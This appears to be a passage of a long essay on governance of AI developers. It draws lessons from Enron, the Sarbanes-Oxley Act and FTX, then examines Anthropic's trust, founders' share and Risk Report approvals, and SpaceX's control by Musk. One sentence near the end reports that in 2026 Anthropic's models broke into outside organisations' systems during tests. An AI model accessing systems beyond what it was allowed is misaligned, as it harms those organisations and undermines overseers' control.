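Enron's code of conduct barred employees from profiting personally from a company that did business with Enron. The chief executive could waive the rule if he found that an arrangement would not harm Enron. In June 1999 Fastow proposed to set up and run a private investment partnership, LJM1, that would trade with Enron. *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002), by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, gives the fullest account of what followed.

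Enron had bought shares in Rhythms NetConnections, an internet company, for $10 million, and their value had risen to about $300 million. Enron had already counted the increase as earnings, so it would have to report a loss if the price fell. LJM1 would cover such a loss "at no cost to Enron" and pay Enron $50 million in cash. An unconnected company would have charged a great deal to insure such a volatile share. The deal relied on Enron's own shares, so Enron was partly insuring itself.

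Kenneth Lay, the chairman and chief executive, approved the waiver and asked the board to ratify it. Enron's rules did not require a board vote, but Andersen had made one a condition of accepting the partnership. Andersen's staff disliked the idea, and one asked in an email why any director "in his or her right mind" would approve it. The directors ratified the waiver by telephone, in a one-hour meeting that also dealt with a stock split, a new corporate jet and a power plant in the Middle East. The board's finance committee, which normally examined such proposals first, had not reviewed this one.

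The second partnership, LJM2, got slightly more attention in October 1999. The finance committee approved it in a 90-minute meeting, and the full board did so the next day. Fastow's bankers released the sales document for outside investors one day later, so he had evidently expected the board to agree. The document named two of Fastow's subordinates as principals, though neither had a waiver, and advertised the officers' inside access to Enron. One director received a copy in the post and threw it away unread. A year later the board approved LJM3 with even less debate.

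### Approval sheets and annual reviews

Most of the directors later told the Senate investigators that the conflict of interest had not troubled them because Enron had controls for it. Before each deal with a partnership, staff had to complete two approval forms and get senior officers to sign them. In October 2000 Fastow told the finance committee that the chief accounting officer, the chief risk officer and Jeffrey Skilling, the company's president, were approving every deal.

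A special committee of Enron's board investigated the partnerships and published the Powers report in February 2002. The report found that staff had completed some deals without the required forms and others without all the required signatures. Skilling testified that he had not known he was supposed to review the deals. The other two officers did sign, but they checked only procedure or risk, not whether the terms were fair to Enron. In at least 13 cases, the negotiators on both sides reported to Fastow.

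Enron's audit committee had to review the deals once a year. In February 2000 it spent 15 to 30 minutes on a one-page list of eight deals, which gave a value and no more than ten words of description for each. Its members never asked to see an approval form, though most forms were only a few pages long. The next year's list included four deals called Raptors. The directors have always said they knew of only three, but nobody asked about the fourth.

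The directors also failed to find out what Fastow was earning. Skilling recalled seeing a handwritten projection of about $5 million over five years. According to CNN Money's *Enron scathed in report* (2002), the Powers report put Fastow's actual gain at $30 million. In May 2000 the finance committee heard that LJM2 expected a return of about 18%. That October the partnerships claimed a 69% return in a report to their own investors, and no Enron director asked to see that report.

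### The directors' defence

All 13 directors whom the Senate staff interviewed rejected the Powers report's conclusion that the board had failed. They said, with some grounds, that managers and Andersen had concealed the problems. Andersen privately put Enron in its highest risk category, and in February 2001 its senior partners met to discuss whether to keep Enron as a client. Yet Andersen approved the accounts every year, and no director recalled it objecting to a particular deal. Robert Jaedicke, the audit committee's chair and a former accounting professor, testified that Andersen usually expressed "comfort" when the committee asked about the transactions.

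The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations accepted that managers had sometimes misled the directors, but found that the board had known about and authorised much of what went wrong. The clearest evidence is the waivers, because nobody needs accounting expertise to see the danger in letting a finance chief negotiate against his own employer. The Powers committee had a reason to be lenient, since one of its three members, Herbert Winokur, had chaired the finance committee that recommended LJM2. The Powers committee still concluded that a more vigilant board could have prevented the abuses or detected them earlier.

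Enron's directors had enough information to ask questions and the authority to refuse proposals, but they were less independent than they looked. Enron paid each of them about $350,000 in cash and shares in 2000, more than twice the average at large US companies. They could recall only two occasions in many years when anyone had voted against a proposal, and they did not normally meet without managers present.

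### What the 2002 Act requires

Andersen had also sold Enron consulting and internal audit services, so it had more than its audit fee to lose by upsetting Enron's managers. The Act put an independent audit committee in charge of the auditor, even at companies with a controlling shareholder. It also bars audit firms from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and requires the partner in charge of an audit to change every five years. *SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014), a review of more than 120 studies, reports that non-audit work fell from almost 51% of what companies paid their auditors in 2002 to about 21% in 2005.

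The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the chief executive and the finance chief to personally certify that each quarterly and annual report contains no material misstatement, that they have evaluated the company's controls, and that they have told the audit committee about any serious weakness. Section 404(a) also requires managers to publish an assessment of the company's financial controls each year, and section 404(b) requires the outside auditor to give its own opinion on those controls.

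A 1977 law required listed companies to have adequate accounting controls, but many did not. In the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, Congress made companies disclose weaknesses in their controls, without prescribing particular controls, and relied on investors and lawsuits to make them fix the problems.

Some of what happened at Enron would be harder under the Act. An auditor who tested a sample of the partnership deals would have found the missing signatures, and Lay and Fastow would have had to vouch personally for the controls. A board may still waive the company's ethics code for a senior finance officer, although the company must now promptly disclose the waiver. If every officer had signed every form, an auditor might have found nothing wrong with Enron's approval process, even though its directors had agreed to a bad arrangement.

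### When the rules begin

The table shows when these requirements begin for a newly listed company under current rules and under proposals made in 2026. The last row comes from the New York Stock Exchange's listing rules, not the Act.

| Requirement | Begins now | Would begin under the 2026 proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Certification by chief executive and finance chief | First quarterly or annual report | No change |
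| Independent audit committee | One independent member at listing, a majority within 90 days, all within a year | No change |
| Managers' assessment of controls | Second annual report | No change |
| Auditor's opinion on controls | Second annual report for large companies, up to five years for many smaller ones, never for the smallest | After five years at the earliest, and only for large companies |
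| Internal audit function | Within one year | Within five years |

Most importantly, the SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026), published in May, would raise the thresholds for the category of large companies that must obtain the auditor's opinion. A company now enters that category once outside investors hold at least $700 million of its shares and it has reported to the SEC for 12 months. The new thresholds would be $2 billion and 60 months, according to Gibson Dunn's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Streamline and Recalibrate Filer Status Determinations*. The SEC had not adopted the change by the end of October.

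If a company listed in November 2026, as Anthropic did, its auditor's first opinion on its controls is due in early 2028, with its accounts for 2027. Under the proposal, that opinion would not be due until early 2032, however large the company became.

Georgiev (2026), a law professor at the University of Miami, wrote in a letter to the SEC that about 1,600 companies would no longer need the opinion, 58% of those that need it now. One of them is GE Vernova, which makes power equipment and has about 75,000 employees. Outside investors hold $144 billion of its shares, but it has been a separate company for less than five years. Georgiev supports simplifying the rules but argues that Congress meant such exemptions for small companies and as temporary help for new ones.

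Some opponents of these proposals have an interest in the outcome. Accounting firms could lose more than $400 million in fees (Umesh, 2026, *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk*), and the Institute of Internal Auditors has asked the SEC to reject the stock exchange's proposal on internal audit (Cohn, 2026, *IIA urges SEC to reject NYSE audit proposal*). But the institute's objection is serious for AI developers, because a company can grow enormously in five years and may never have had internal auditors before it listed.

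Regulators are also revising the rules for audit firms. The PCAOB proposed dropping a requirement that the largest firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. In November the SEC approved amendments to the quality-control standard, which takes effect on 15 December 2026 (Bramwell 2026, *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*).

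### Did the Act work?

Financial reporting seems to have improved after 2002. One study in Coates and Srinivasan's review found that the share of detected frauds that auditors uncovered rose from 6% to 24%. The share of companies whose auditors found their controls ineffective fell from 16.9% in 2005 to 2.4% in 2010, but the PCAOB relaxed its testing standard in 2007, so auditors may have missed more of the existing problems. Researchers also cannot easily separate the Act's effects from those of the scandals. Investors and directors would probably have become more careful after Enron anyway, and the Act covered all large listed companies, which left no similar group for comparison.

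Small companies offer a better test, because the SEC delayed section 404 for those worth less than $75 million. Peter Iliev compared companies just above and just below that threshold and found that section 404 raised audit fees by 86% in 2004, or about $528,000 for an average company worth $135 million. Two other researchers used the same threshold to test the claim that the Act made companies too cautious to invest. They found that investment had fallen by a similar amount in both groups, and that the decline had begun before the Act.

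Congress later made small companies' exemption from the auditor's opinion permanent. *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption* (Ge, Koester and McVay, 2017) estimates that exempt companies saved $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014. But some of them wrongly reported that their controls were effective and did not fix them, which lowered their operating performance by an estimated total of $719 million over the same period.

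Ge and her co-authors also estimated that concealing the weaknesses delayed a $935 million fall in the companies' market value. Shareholders who sold before the fall gained at the expense of those who bought, so the $935 million should not be added to the $719 million as a further loss to the economy. Even without the $935 million, the exemption cost almost twice what it saved. The estimate is uncertain because researchers cannot directly observe a weakness that a company has not reported.

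These studies do not settle whether a reported weakness predicts fraud. A direct test would follow companies with and without reported weaknesses and compare how many were later found to have committed fraud. It would also have to adjust for auditors looking harder at companies they already distrust.

The rules are expensive. The 1,000 largest US companies spent an average of $5.9 million each on section 404 in its first year. Costs then fell, and by 2012 companies worth less than $10 billion were paying about $350,000 a year for the auditor's opinion. In an SEC survey of about 2,900 companies, only 19% said that section 404's benefits outweighed its costs after the 2007 reforms, and another 20% thought the two were equal. Managers may underrate the benefits, many of which go to investors. But some directors told interviewers that the focus on compliance drew attention away from managing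 risk, which would be a serious drawback at an AI developer.

Small companies bear a heavier burden, although large ones pay more in total, according to GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a report by Congress's audit agency. The fee is no reason for a developer that spends billions of dollars on computing to go without the auditor's opinion. In 2011, SEC staff found no conclusive evidence that the opinion affected listings, the Journal of Accountancy reported, although the SEC hopes that lighter rules will encourage more companies to list.

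### FTX: investors' money without controls

FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange founded in 2019, was a private company, so it did not have to meet the Act's requirements on audit committees and financial controls. Some of the world's most sophisticated investors had valued it at tens of billions of dollars, according to Axios' *FTX's new chief takes aim at former CEO Sam Bankman-Fried* (2022). It went bankrupt in November 2022. Its new chief executive, John Ray, who had managed Enron after its collapse, told the bankruptcy court that he had never seen "such a complete failure of corporate controls".

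Ray's declaration also described a complete absence of trustworthy financial information (Fortune, 2022). Employees had requested payments in an online chat, and supervisors had approved them with emojis. FTX left investigators far less documentation than Enron, where they could read the minutes and see which approval forms lacked a signature.

In April 2023 Ray's team published a report on FTX's controls. The team found that a handful of employees had "virtually limitless power" to transfer money and to hire and fire, according to Kitco's *FTX's first interim report since bankruptcy reveals massive failures* (2023). Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder, had rejected or postponed advice to improve the controls. The team also accused the group's leaders of stifling dissent and mixing customers' money with the company's own (ABI's *FTX Collapsed Due to 'Hubris, Incompetence, and Greed,' Says First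 Debtors' Report*).

Ray's team represented the bankrupt companies, so it was not neutral, and it had been unable to interview three of Bankman-Fried's closest colleagues. But all three had pleaded guilty to criminal charges, and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud later that year.

Investors in a private company can demand a seat on the board, audited accounts or a veto over large payments before they invest. FTX's investors did not get working controls, whatever they asked for. When investors compete to fund a fast-growing company, its founder can turn away those who demand the most controls.

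Even if FTX had been listed on a stock market, it might have collapsed before an auditor had to give an opinion on its controls. FTX lasted about three and a half years, and the SEC's proposal would let a company go that long without such an opinion, even if it listed on the day it was founded.

### What these rules would secure at an AI developer

A developer with working financial controls can tell its directors how much cash it has, what it has promised to pay and who approved each contract. Directors need this information to judge whether the company can afford to stop. For example, the estimate that Anthropic could pay for a 90-day delay relied on figures the company had to publish before listing its shares.

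Good records also help directors deal with conflicts of interest such as Altman's and D'Angelo's shares in OpenAI's supplier Cerebras. Disclosure alone is not enough, since Enron's directors knew about Fastow's conflict. Before approving a contract with such a supplier, directors should see a competing offer and how much their colleague stands to gain. Someone who does not report to that colleague should negotiate the contract.

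The Act does much less for safety than for financial reporting. Chief executives certify the whole annual report, including anything it says about safety, so they could be personally liable for a false statement about it. But the auditor's opinion does not cover safety tests. An AI developer's directors could therefore waive a requirement of their safety framework in a one-hour telephone meeting, as Enron's directors waived their code of conduct, without creating a weakness in the company's financial controls.

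## Anthropic: a trust, a founders' share and a stock-market listing

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, so the Sarbanes-Oxley Act now helps protect its new shareholders from false accounts. Those shareholders have almost no say in running the company. A trust whose members own no Anthropic stock elects most of the directors, and a single share belonging to the seven co-founders outvotes everybody else on most other matters. Investors still bought the shares, which opened at $111.50 against an offer price of $83 and briefly valued Anthropic at more than $2 trillion, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*.

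### Five classes of shares

Anthropic described five classes of stock in the registration statement it filed in October. Three carry votes but no claim on the company's profits.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% on most matters | No |
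| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes most of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |

Anthropic set up the trust in 2023. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that the trust was to elect a gradually increasing number of directors. The plan for a founders' share, which would carry extra votes, emerged in August 2026. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* noted that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes before.

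Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that each co-founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares. Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a charitable fund, which implies a total of roughly 17 billion shares. The seven co-founders therefore own about a tenth of Anthropic but control more than half of the general vote. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. That would leave them with about 2% of the company and fewer Class A votes, but the founders' share would still carry 50.1% of the general vote.

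If four of the seven co-founders support a proposal, the founders' share is voted for it and it passes, even if every other shareholder objects. Without a majority among the co-founders, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so the Class A holders in effect decide. For example, if 70% of Class A votes go against a proposal, so do 70% of the votes from the founders' share.

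Fewer co-founders are needed for a majority as others leave. With three left, two could cast 50.1% of the vote. The founders' share lapses if there are fewer than three co-founders for 90 days. Directors will then serve staggered three-year terms in three groups, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, which carried a Reuters report on the filing.

### A majority that depends on one seat

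The trust can elect four of Anthropic's seven directors, but only three of those four seats were filled in October 2026. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a summary of the charter just before the listing, lists the trust's directors as Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, Chris Liddell, a former White House official, and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. The other three directors were Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei, who is Anthropic's president and chairs the board, and Yasmin Razavi, whom preferred shareholders had elected.

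With one seat empty, the board could split three against three, and under that charter the chief executive broke any tie. The trust's three directors could not have ordered a pause that Amodei opposed without a vote from his sister or Razavi. They would also have needed one of those votes to dismiss him, because a tied motion normally fails.

Filling the fourth seat would give the trust a majority. But Sharma points out that the charter Anthropic proposed for the listing sets additional approval requirements for one of the trust's seats. If that approval must come from outside the trust, whoever grants it can keep the board evenly split by withholding it. The founders' share now elects every director the trust does not, including the successor to the one the preferred investors chose, so Anthropic's outside investors no longer have a director of their own.

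A chief executive who controls a company's votes can usually remove directors who try to dismiss him. At Anthropic, only the trust can normally remove the directors it has elected, so a full set of four could vote against Amodei without losing their seats for it.

### How the trust could lose its powers

The trust's right to elect directors has no expiry date, but others can take it away. Under the charter that loops examined, converting the trust's share into an ordinary one required the trust's consent and supermajorities of several classes of shareholders.

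The route was in a separate trust agreement, which Anthropic had not yet published. In 2023 Anthropic had said that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The lawyers who described the arrangement for the Harvard forum called this "a kind of failsafe" against the trustees. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued instead that a trust investors could override, by a vote whose terms were secret, might have no real power.

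Anthropic filed the agreement in October 2026, and the main concern is now the co-founders and employees. Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that the two groups can together overrule the trust. A month earlier, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had described the employees' special stock as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues. Public shareholders are much less of a threat to the trust because, according to the filing, they will generally be unable to affect the outcome of any vote.

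OpenAI's employees had no vote in November 2023, but their threat to leave helped bring Sam Altman back. Anthropic's employees could have a similar influence through a formal vote. If the trust's directors dismissed Amodei and the other co-founders wanted him back, their votes might decide whether the trust kept its powers. Employees who own shares would have a financial reason to support a popular chief executive. But many people join Anthropic because they worry about AI's dangers, and employees could also refuse to help the co-founders abolish the trust. The vote is therefore a check on both the trust and the co-founders.

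However, it excludes some of the people most likely to object. According to Rijo, employees lose this voting stock if they join a rival, so someone who resigns over safety and goes to another developer has no vote in a later dispute.

Without the trust's share, Anthropic would still be a public benefit corporation whose directors have to consider its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly and for humanity's lasting good. But nobody independent of the co-founders would choose most of the directors who interpret that purpose.

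### Who can sue

The trustees, Anthropic itself and the company that holds the founders' share can each enforce the trust agreement in court. Sharma reports that outside shareholders can do so only if they have held, alone or as a group, at least 10% of the relevant votes continuously for a year, and they must keep that stake until the lawsuit ends. The 10% calculation leaves out the founders' share and any shares that trustees own.

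If half of Anthropic's 17 billion shares carry votes, a tenth of the voting shares would have cost about $70 billion at the offer price. But investors need only $2 million of stock in a listed public benefit corporation to sue over how its directors have balanced profit against its public purpose. Such a suit would be hard to win, because Delaware law protects any informed and disinterested decision that a person of sound judgment could approve.

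The gap matters most if everyone who can easily sue has agreed to the breach. Suppose the co-founders wanted a compliant director and the trustees gave in, contrary to the trust agreement. The trustees, the company and the co-founders would all have agreed, so only an investor with tens of billions of dollars in the company could challenge the breach. OpenAI's arrangement is stronger in this respect because California's attorney general can go to court over its safety committee's powers without owning shares.

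### From a risk report to a release

Before each release, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, analyses whether the new model could help people carry out cyberattacks. The company then decides case by case whether to release the model, delay it, restrict access to it or withhold it from general use. Sharma drew this description from the October filing.

Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's safety framework, staff set out the dangers and protections in a Risk Report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive who oversees the policy, then make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and on what to develop or release. Anthropic's first two Responsible Scaling Officers, Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan, are both co-founders. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026)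 lists both as members of the company that holds the founders' share.

The board has a safety and risk committee that helps oversee model safety and security. In October its members were Liddell and Narasimhan. Both owe their seats to the trust, which makes the committee more independent of management than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. But neither has worked as an AI researcher, whereas a professor of machine learning chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which also has an explicit power to halt a release. Anthropic's full board could order a halt, but according to Sharma's account of the filing, its committee only helps with oversight.

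The two executives cannot decide alone if Anthropic's plan relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk other developers already create. In that case, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report.

Suppose a new Anthropic model would create a 5% chance of a catastrophic cyberattack next year if it were the only one of its kind. Few people would accept that risk. But if rivals' models already created a 10% chance, releasing Anthropic's might raise it only to 10.1%, because most attackers could use any of them. Managers could then argue that the release adds a tenth of a percentage point. Each rival could say the same, and if they all accept the argument, none of them has a reason to stop. The rule therefore brings in the overseers in the cases where managers' reasoning is most likely to justify almost anything.

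This rule also reconciles two descriptions of the trust that seem to conflict. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reports that the trust can stop company decisions. Popular AI notes that, according to the filing, the trust has no authority over strategy or day-to-day management. The trust can withhold approval of one type of Risk Report, but otherwise it acts through the directors it elects and the advice it gives.

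The weak point is the word "heavily", because managers produce the Risk Report and can probably avoid the extra approvals by basing their case mainly on something else, such as the strength of Anthropic's safeguards. JPMorgan's investment office had a similar advantage when one of its own staff built the model that measured its risk. Sharma asks who makes sure that the required approvals come before a release, and how Anthropic would resolve a disagreement among managers, the board and the trust. The trust could partly answer these questions by asking to see every Risk Report in draft and deciding which ones need its approval.

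### What the listing added

Before October 2026, outsiders had to guess at the terms of the trust agreement. Anthropic's filing included that agreement, the co-founders' agreement and the proposed charter among its 33 exhibits. Two other exhibits give Dario Amodei the irrevocable right to vote shares belonging to two charities. These votes matter little while the founders' share exists, but they could help him if the co-founders ever failed to agree.

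The filing also creates legal risk for directors. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares in the offering can sue the company and its directors if the registration statement contained a material falsehood, though directors are not liable if they can show that they took reasonable care to check it. The statement describes how Anthropic reviews its models. If the red team had never carried out the analysis it describes, investors might have a claim, provided the omission mattered to the value of their shares. They would have no claim if Anthropic carried out the analysis and released a dangerous model anyway.

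Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz found that the company discussed these risks only briefly, and thought it was playing down both the danger and its willingness to make sacrifices for safety. It had a commercial reason to do so, since investors might pay less for shares in a company that expected to hold back its products. But a vague warning gives shareholders and overseers little to hold the company to.

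Even a controlled company must have an independent audit committee, and Nasdaq normally requires at least three members after the transition periods. The Amodeis cannot serve because they are executives. That left four outside directors in October, two of whom formed the safety and risk committee, so at least one person would have to sit on both committees unless Anthropic appointed more outside directors. An overlap can help, because a director who knows what a computing contract costs will understand the expense of a delay. It also means more work for a few part-time directors who have duties at their own companies or on other boards.

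Because the trust elects a majority of the board, Anthropic counts as a controlled company under Nasdaq's rules and does not need an independent committee to nominate directors. It has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee, Reuters reported.

Anthropic changed its accounting firm before the listing. Its exhibits include consents from two auditors and a letter from the former auditor, which regulators require so that investors can see whether that firm agrees with the company's account of the change. Private companies often change auditors when they prepare to sell shares, and the change does not by itself suggest a dispute.

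The financial statements in a prospectus are audited, but the controls behind them usually are not. A prospectus should warn investors of any material weakness the company already knows about. The absence of a warning is only modest reassurance, because nobody has had to test the controls for a public report. Dario Amodei and the finance chief must already certify Anthropic's reports, but the auditor's first opinion on the controls is not due until early 2028.

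Shareholders also receive a report on the company's public purpose, which Delaware requires at least every two years and Anthropic has promised to publish annually. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) assesses progress in five areas, starting with solving the technical problems of AI safety. It closes with a commentary from the trust, which gives the trustees a regular opportunity to disagree with management in public.

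### Who chose to hold back

Anthropic made three decisions in 2026 that bear on whether anyone inside the company will slow it down. Its overseers are not known to have forced managers to hold back in any of them.

The trust reportedly influenced a decision to give one model only a limited release. This is plausible, because trustees can advise the board and management on any subject. But Anthropic had its own reasons to keep a model with dangerous abilities away from most users, including its legal liability if someone misused it, so managers may already have favored a limited release. The trust's influence would be much clearer if managers had first proposed a general release and narrowed it after the trustees objected. Minutes or dated drafts of the release plan could show whether that happened without revealing anything dangerous about the model.

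In February Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Under the version of the Responsible Scaling Policy then in force, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes and the board approved them after consulting the trust, so both the board and the trust had a formal role. Narasimhan did not join the board until April, so the trust's appointees do not seem to have been a majority then, though they could still have objected publicly.

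Anthropic argued that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. It may be right, and a company that falls behind also loses some of its influence over rivals and governments. But the old commitment was meant for this situation, since a promise to pause only if rivals also pause does not restrain anyone in a race. JPMorgan's managers also had a reasonable case for relaxing a limit just as it began to bind. In November a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and its organisers cited the February decision. More than 1,000 people signed it within a week.

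The third decision is the best evidence of restraint. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also stopped general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable.

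This happened 11 days after the listing, when a chief executive might be most anxious to please new shareholders. Anthropic acted before its rivals had agreed to do anything similar, although it had just told investors that a slowdown needed to be industry-wide. But smaller-scale research continues during the delay. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. If that is roughly right, the main benefit will come from what Anthropic does with the six weeks.

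Amodei presented the delay as management's choice, and there is no public sign that the board or the trust required it. The delay is therefore good evidence of his intentions but weak evidence of Anthropic's controls. Managers who can delay a training run voluntarily can also restart it in January before the security work is finished. The board could make the delay more binding by specifying what the company must complete first and requiring board approval to restart.

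### The case for the trust, and the case against it

The trust's defenders first point to the trustees' incentives, since the trustees hold no equity. Anthropic explains in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it wanted directors to have the accountability and incentives to balance profit against the public interest when a decision would have effects far beyond the company. When Ben Bernanke, the former head of the Federal Reserve, became a trustee, Anthropic (2026) described the trust as "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI". Few companies give such a body control over most board seats.

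The founders' share can help in the same way, since investors cannot vote Amodei out for missing a revenue target. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicted that Anthropic would spend its first years on the stock market asking investors for patience while it burned billions of dollars. The company told investors that its co-founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", and November's delay gives that claim some support. Investors also seem comfortable with unequal votes. Lichtenberg cites figures from finance professor Jay Ritter showing that technology companies with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years. The share classes may not have caused this, because founders of the most promising companies are best placed to demand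 extra votes.

Critics reply that the protection covers any decision the co-founders make, including a reckless one. They also doubt that the trust is independent enough to correct such a decision. Anthropic's board, which included Dario and Daniela Amodei, chose the first five trustees. Existing trustees now choose new ones, but Anthropic says they do so "in consultation with" the company. Trustees chosen this way may feel loyal to the founders even if they hold no stock.

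The objection about the first trustees has become less important, because only one of the original five, Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, was still a trustee in October 2026. Consulting Anthropic about candidates also doesn't give it a veto, and it is reasonable to ask a company whether a candidate has a conflict of interest. Still, trustees serve one-year terms, and one of the five seats was vacant. The trust could show its independence by publishing how it finds candidates and by appointing someone who has criticised the company, as the OpenAI Foundation did when it appointed Paul Christiano.

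Christiano was one of Anthropic's first trustees, and his departure reduced the trust's technical knowledge, which critics also question. In October the other trustees were Bernanke, Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance, not for AI safety. If Anthropic told these trustees that a model could not help anyone build a biological weapon, they could ask sensible questions about the evidence, but they could not easily repeat the tests or tell if the testers had tried too little.

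Stubbs has some of the relevant experience, since he belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on national security and often have to assess technical claims outside their own fields. Bernanke knows from the Federal Reserve how supervisors deal with institutions that understand their own risks better than anyone else does. Most boards rely on experts for technical judgments, and the trust could too if the experts reported directly to it. METR's staff now have access to Anthropic's internal systems and could give the trustees the evidence that Anthropic removes from public reports.

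Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected the listing to put increasing pressure on the arrangement. Public shareholders can apply little of that pressure by voting, but a falling share price also affects employees who own stock, and their votes could help the co-founders overrule the trust.

### The five questions

The trustees depend mostly on managers to tell them about a problem in time. A Risk Report that needs their approval should reach them before a release. They would not have learned from it about the 2026 incidents in which Anthropic's models broke into outside organisations' systems, because those happened during tests. A duty to tell the trust and the safety committee about any such incident within a day would be easy to add.

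The trust's power to change who sits on the board is strong but slow to use, because finding candidates takes weeks, while a release decision may take days. If the trust disagreed with a release, it would need its directors to act at once, and three directors on a board of six could not prevail alone. Filling the empty seat would strengthen the trust's authority more than any new rule would.

The trustees, unlAnthropic's executives, are independent of the company's share price. At the opening price, each co-founder's shares were worth almost $27 billion, so a 10% fall would cost each about $2.7 billion on paper. Even after they give away 80% of their equity, the same fall would cost each more than $500 million. The trust's share would be worth nothing whether or not the price fell. The OpenAI Foundation, by contrast, depends on its stake in OpenAI to pay for its charitable work.

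Anthropic's finances and the November decision both suggest that it can withstand a short delay. Nobody has tested whether it could withstand a dispute between the trust and the co-founders. Amodei would have six close allies with a controlling vote, and rivals would be eager to hire any staff who left. The trust's directors could prepare by agreeing on an interim chief executive in advance, which OpenAI's directors failed to do.

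Outside enforcement is the weakest part of Anthropic's governance. California can penalise Anthropic under SB 53 for breaking its published safety framework, but it cannot enforce a commitment to pause that the company has withdrawn. No attorney general has an agreement with Anthropic like the one that protects OpenAI's safety committee. If the trustees do not defend their own powers, only the company and its co-founders have a practical right to do so.

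## SpaceX, Meta and Alphabet: AI labs under founders' voting control

In February 2026 the rocket company SpaceX bought xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok. Elon Musk ran both companies, and he controlled more than 82% of SpaceX's votes when it listed its shares in June, according to Digital Journal's *All in on Musk, SpaceX's self-declared 'dream weaver'* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg holds about 60% of the votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold slightly more than half at Alphabet, Google's parent company. All three companies have independent audit committees, but their founders can normally vote out any director who opposes them.

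### How Musk controls SpaceX

SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes two classes of voting shares. The public buys Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Class B shares carry ten, and Musk owns nearly all of them. Class B holders also elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, which is five on a board of eight. All shareholders vote on the other three, but Musk has enough votes to choose those too.

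In October SpaceX had about 8.25 billion Class A shares and 5.33 billion Class B shares, according to SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026). Class B made up 39% of the shares but 87% of the votes. About a fifth of all the votes came from 1.3 billion shares that Musk can already vote but has not yet earned. He keeps 1 billion of them only if SpaceX reaches a series of market values and a million people live in a permanent colony on Mars. The rest depend on market values and on data centres in space.

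Musk is SpaceX's chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman. Only a majority of the Class B votes can remove him as chief executive, as chairman or from the board, so SpaceX's board, unlike most, cannot dismiss its chief executive. Three public pension officials pointed out that he can therefore lose his job only by voting against himself, as Tully (2026) reported in *‘It’s crazy’: SpaceX could set records as the least shareholder-friendly public company*. Class B holders can elect most of the board as long as a single Class B share exists, whereas Anthropic's founders' share lapses if too few co-founders remain.

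### What a controlled company may skip

The table shows which of the usual rules Nasdaq waives for a controlled company, and what SpaceX planned for its listing.

| Usual requirement | For a controlled company | SpaceX's plan in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Most directors are independent | Waived | Five of eight counted as independent |
| Only independent directors set pay and nominate directors | Waived | Two of the three committee members counted as independent |
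| Independent audit committee | Still applies | Two members, with a third to join within a year |
| Reports on financial controls by managers and the outside auditor | Still apply | Both in the second annual report |

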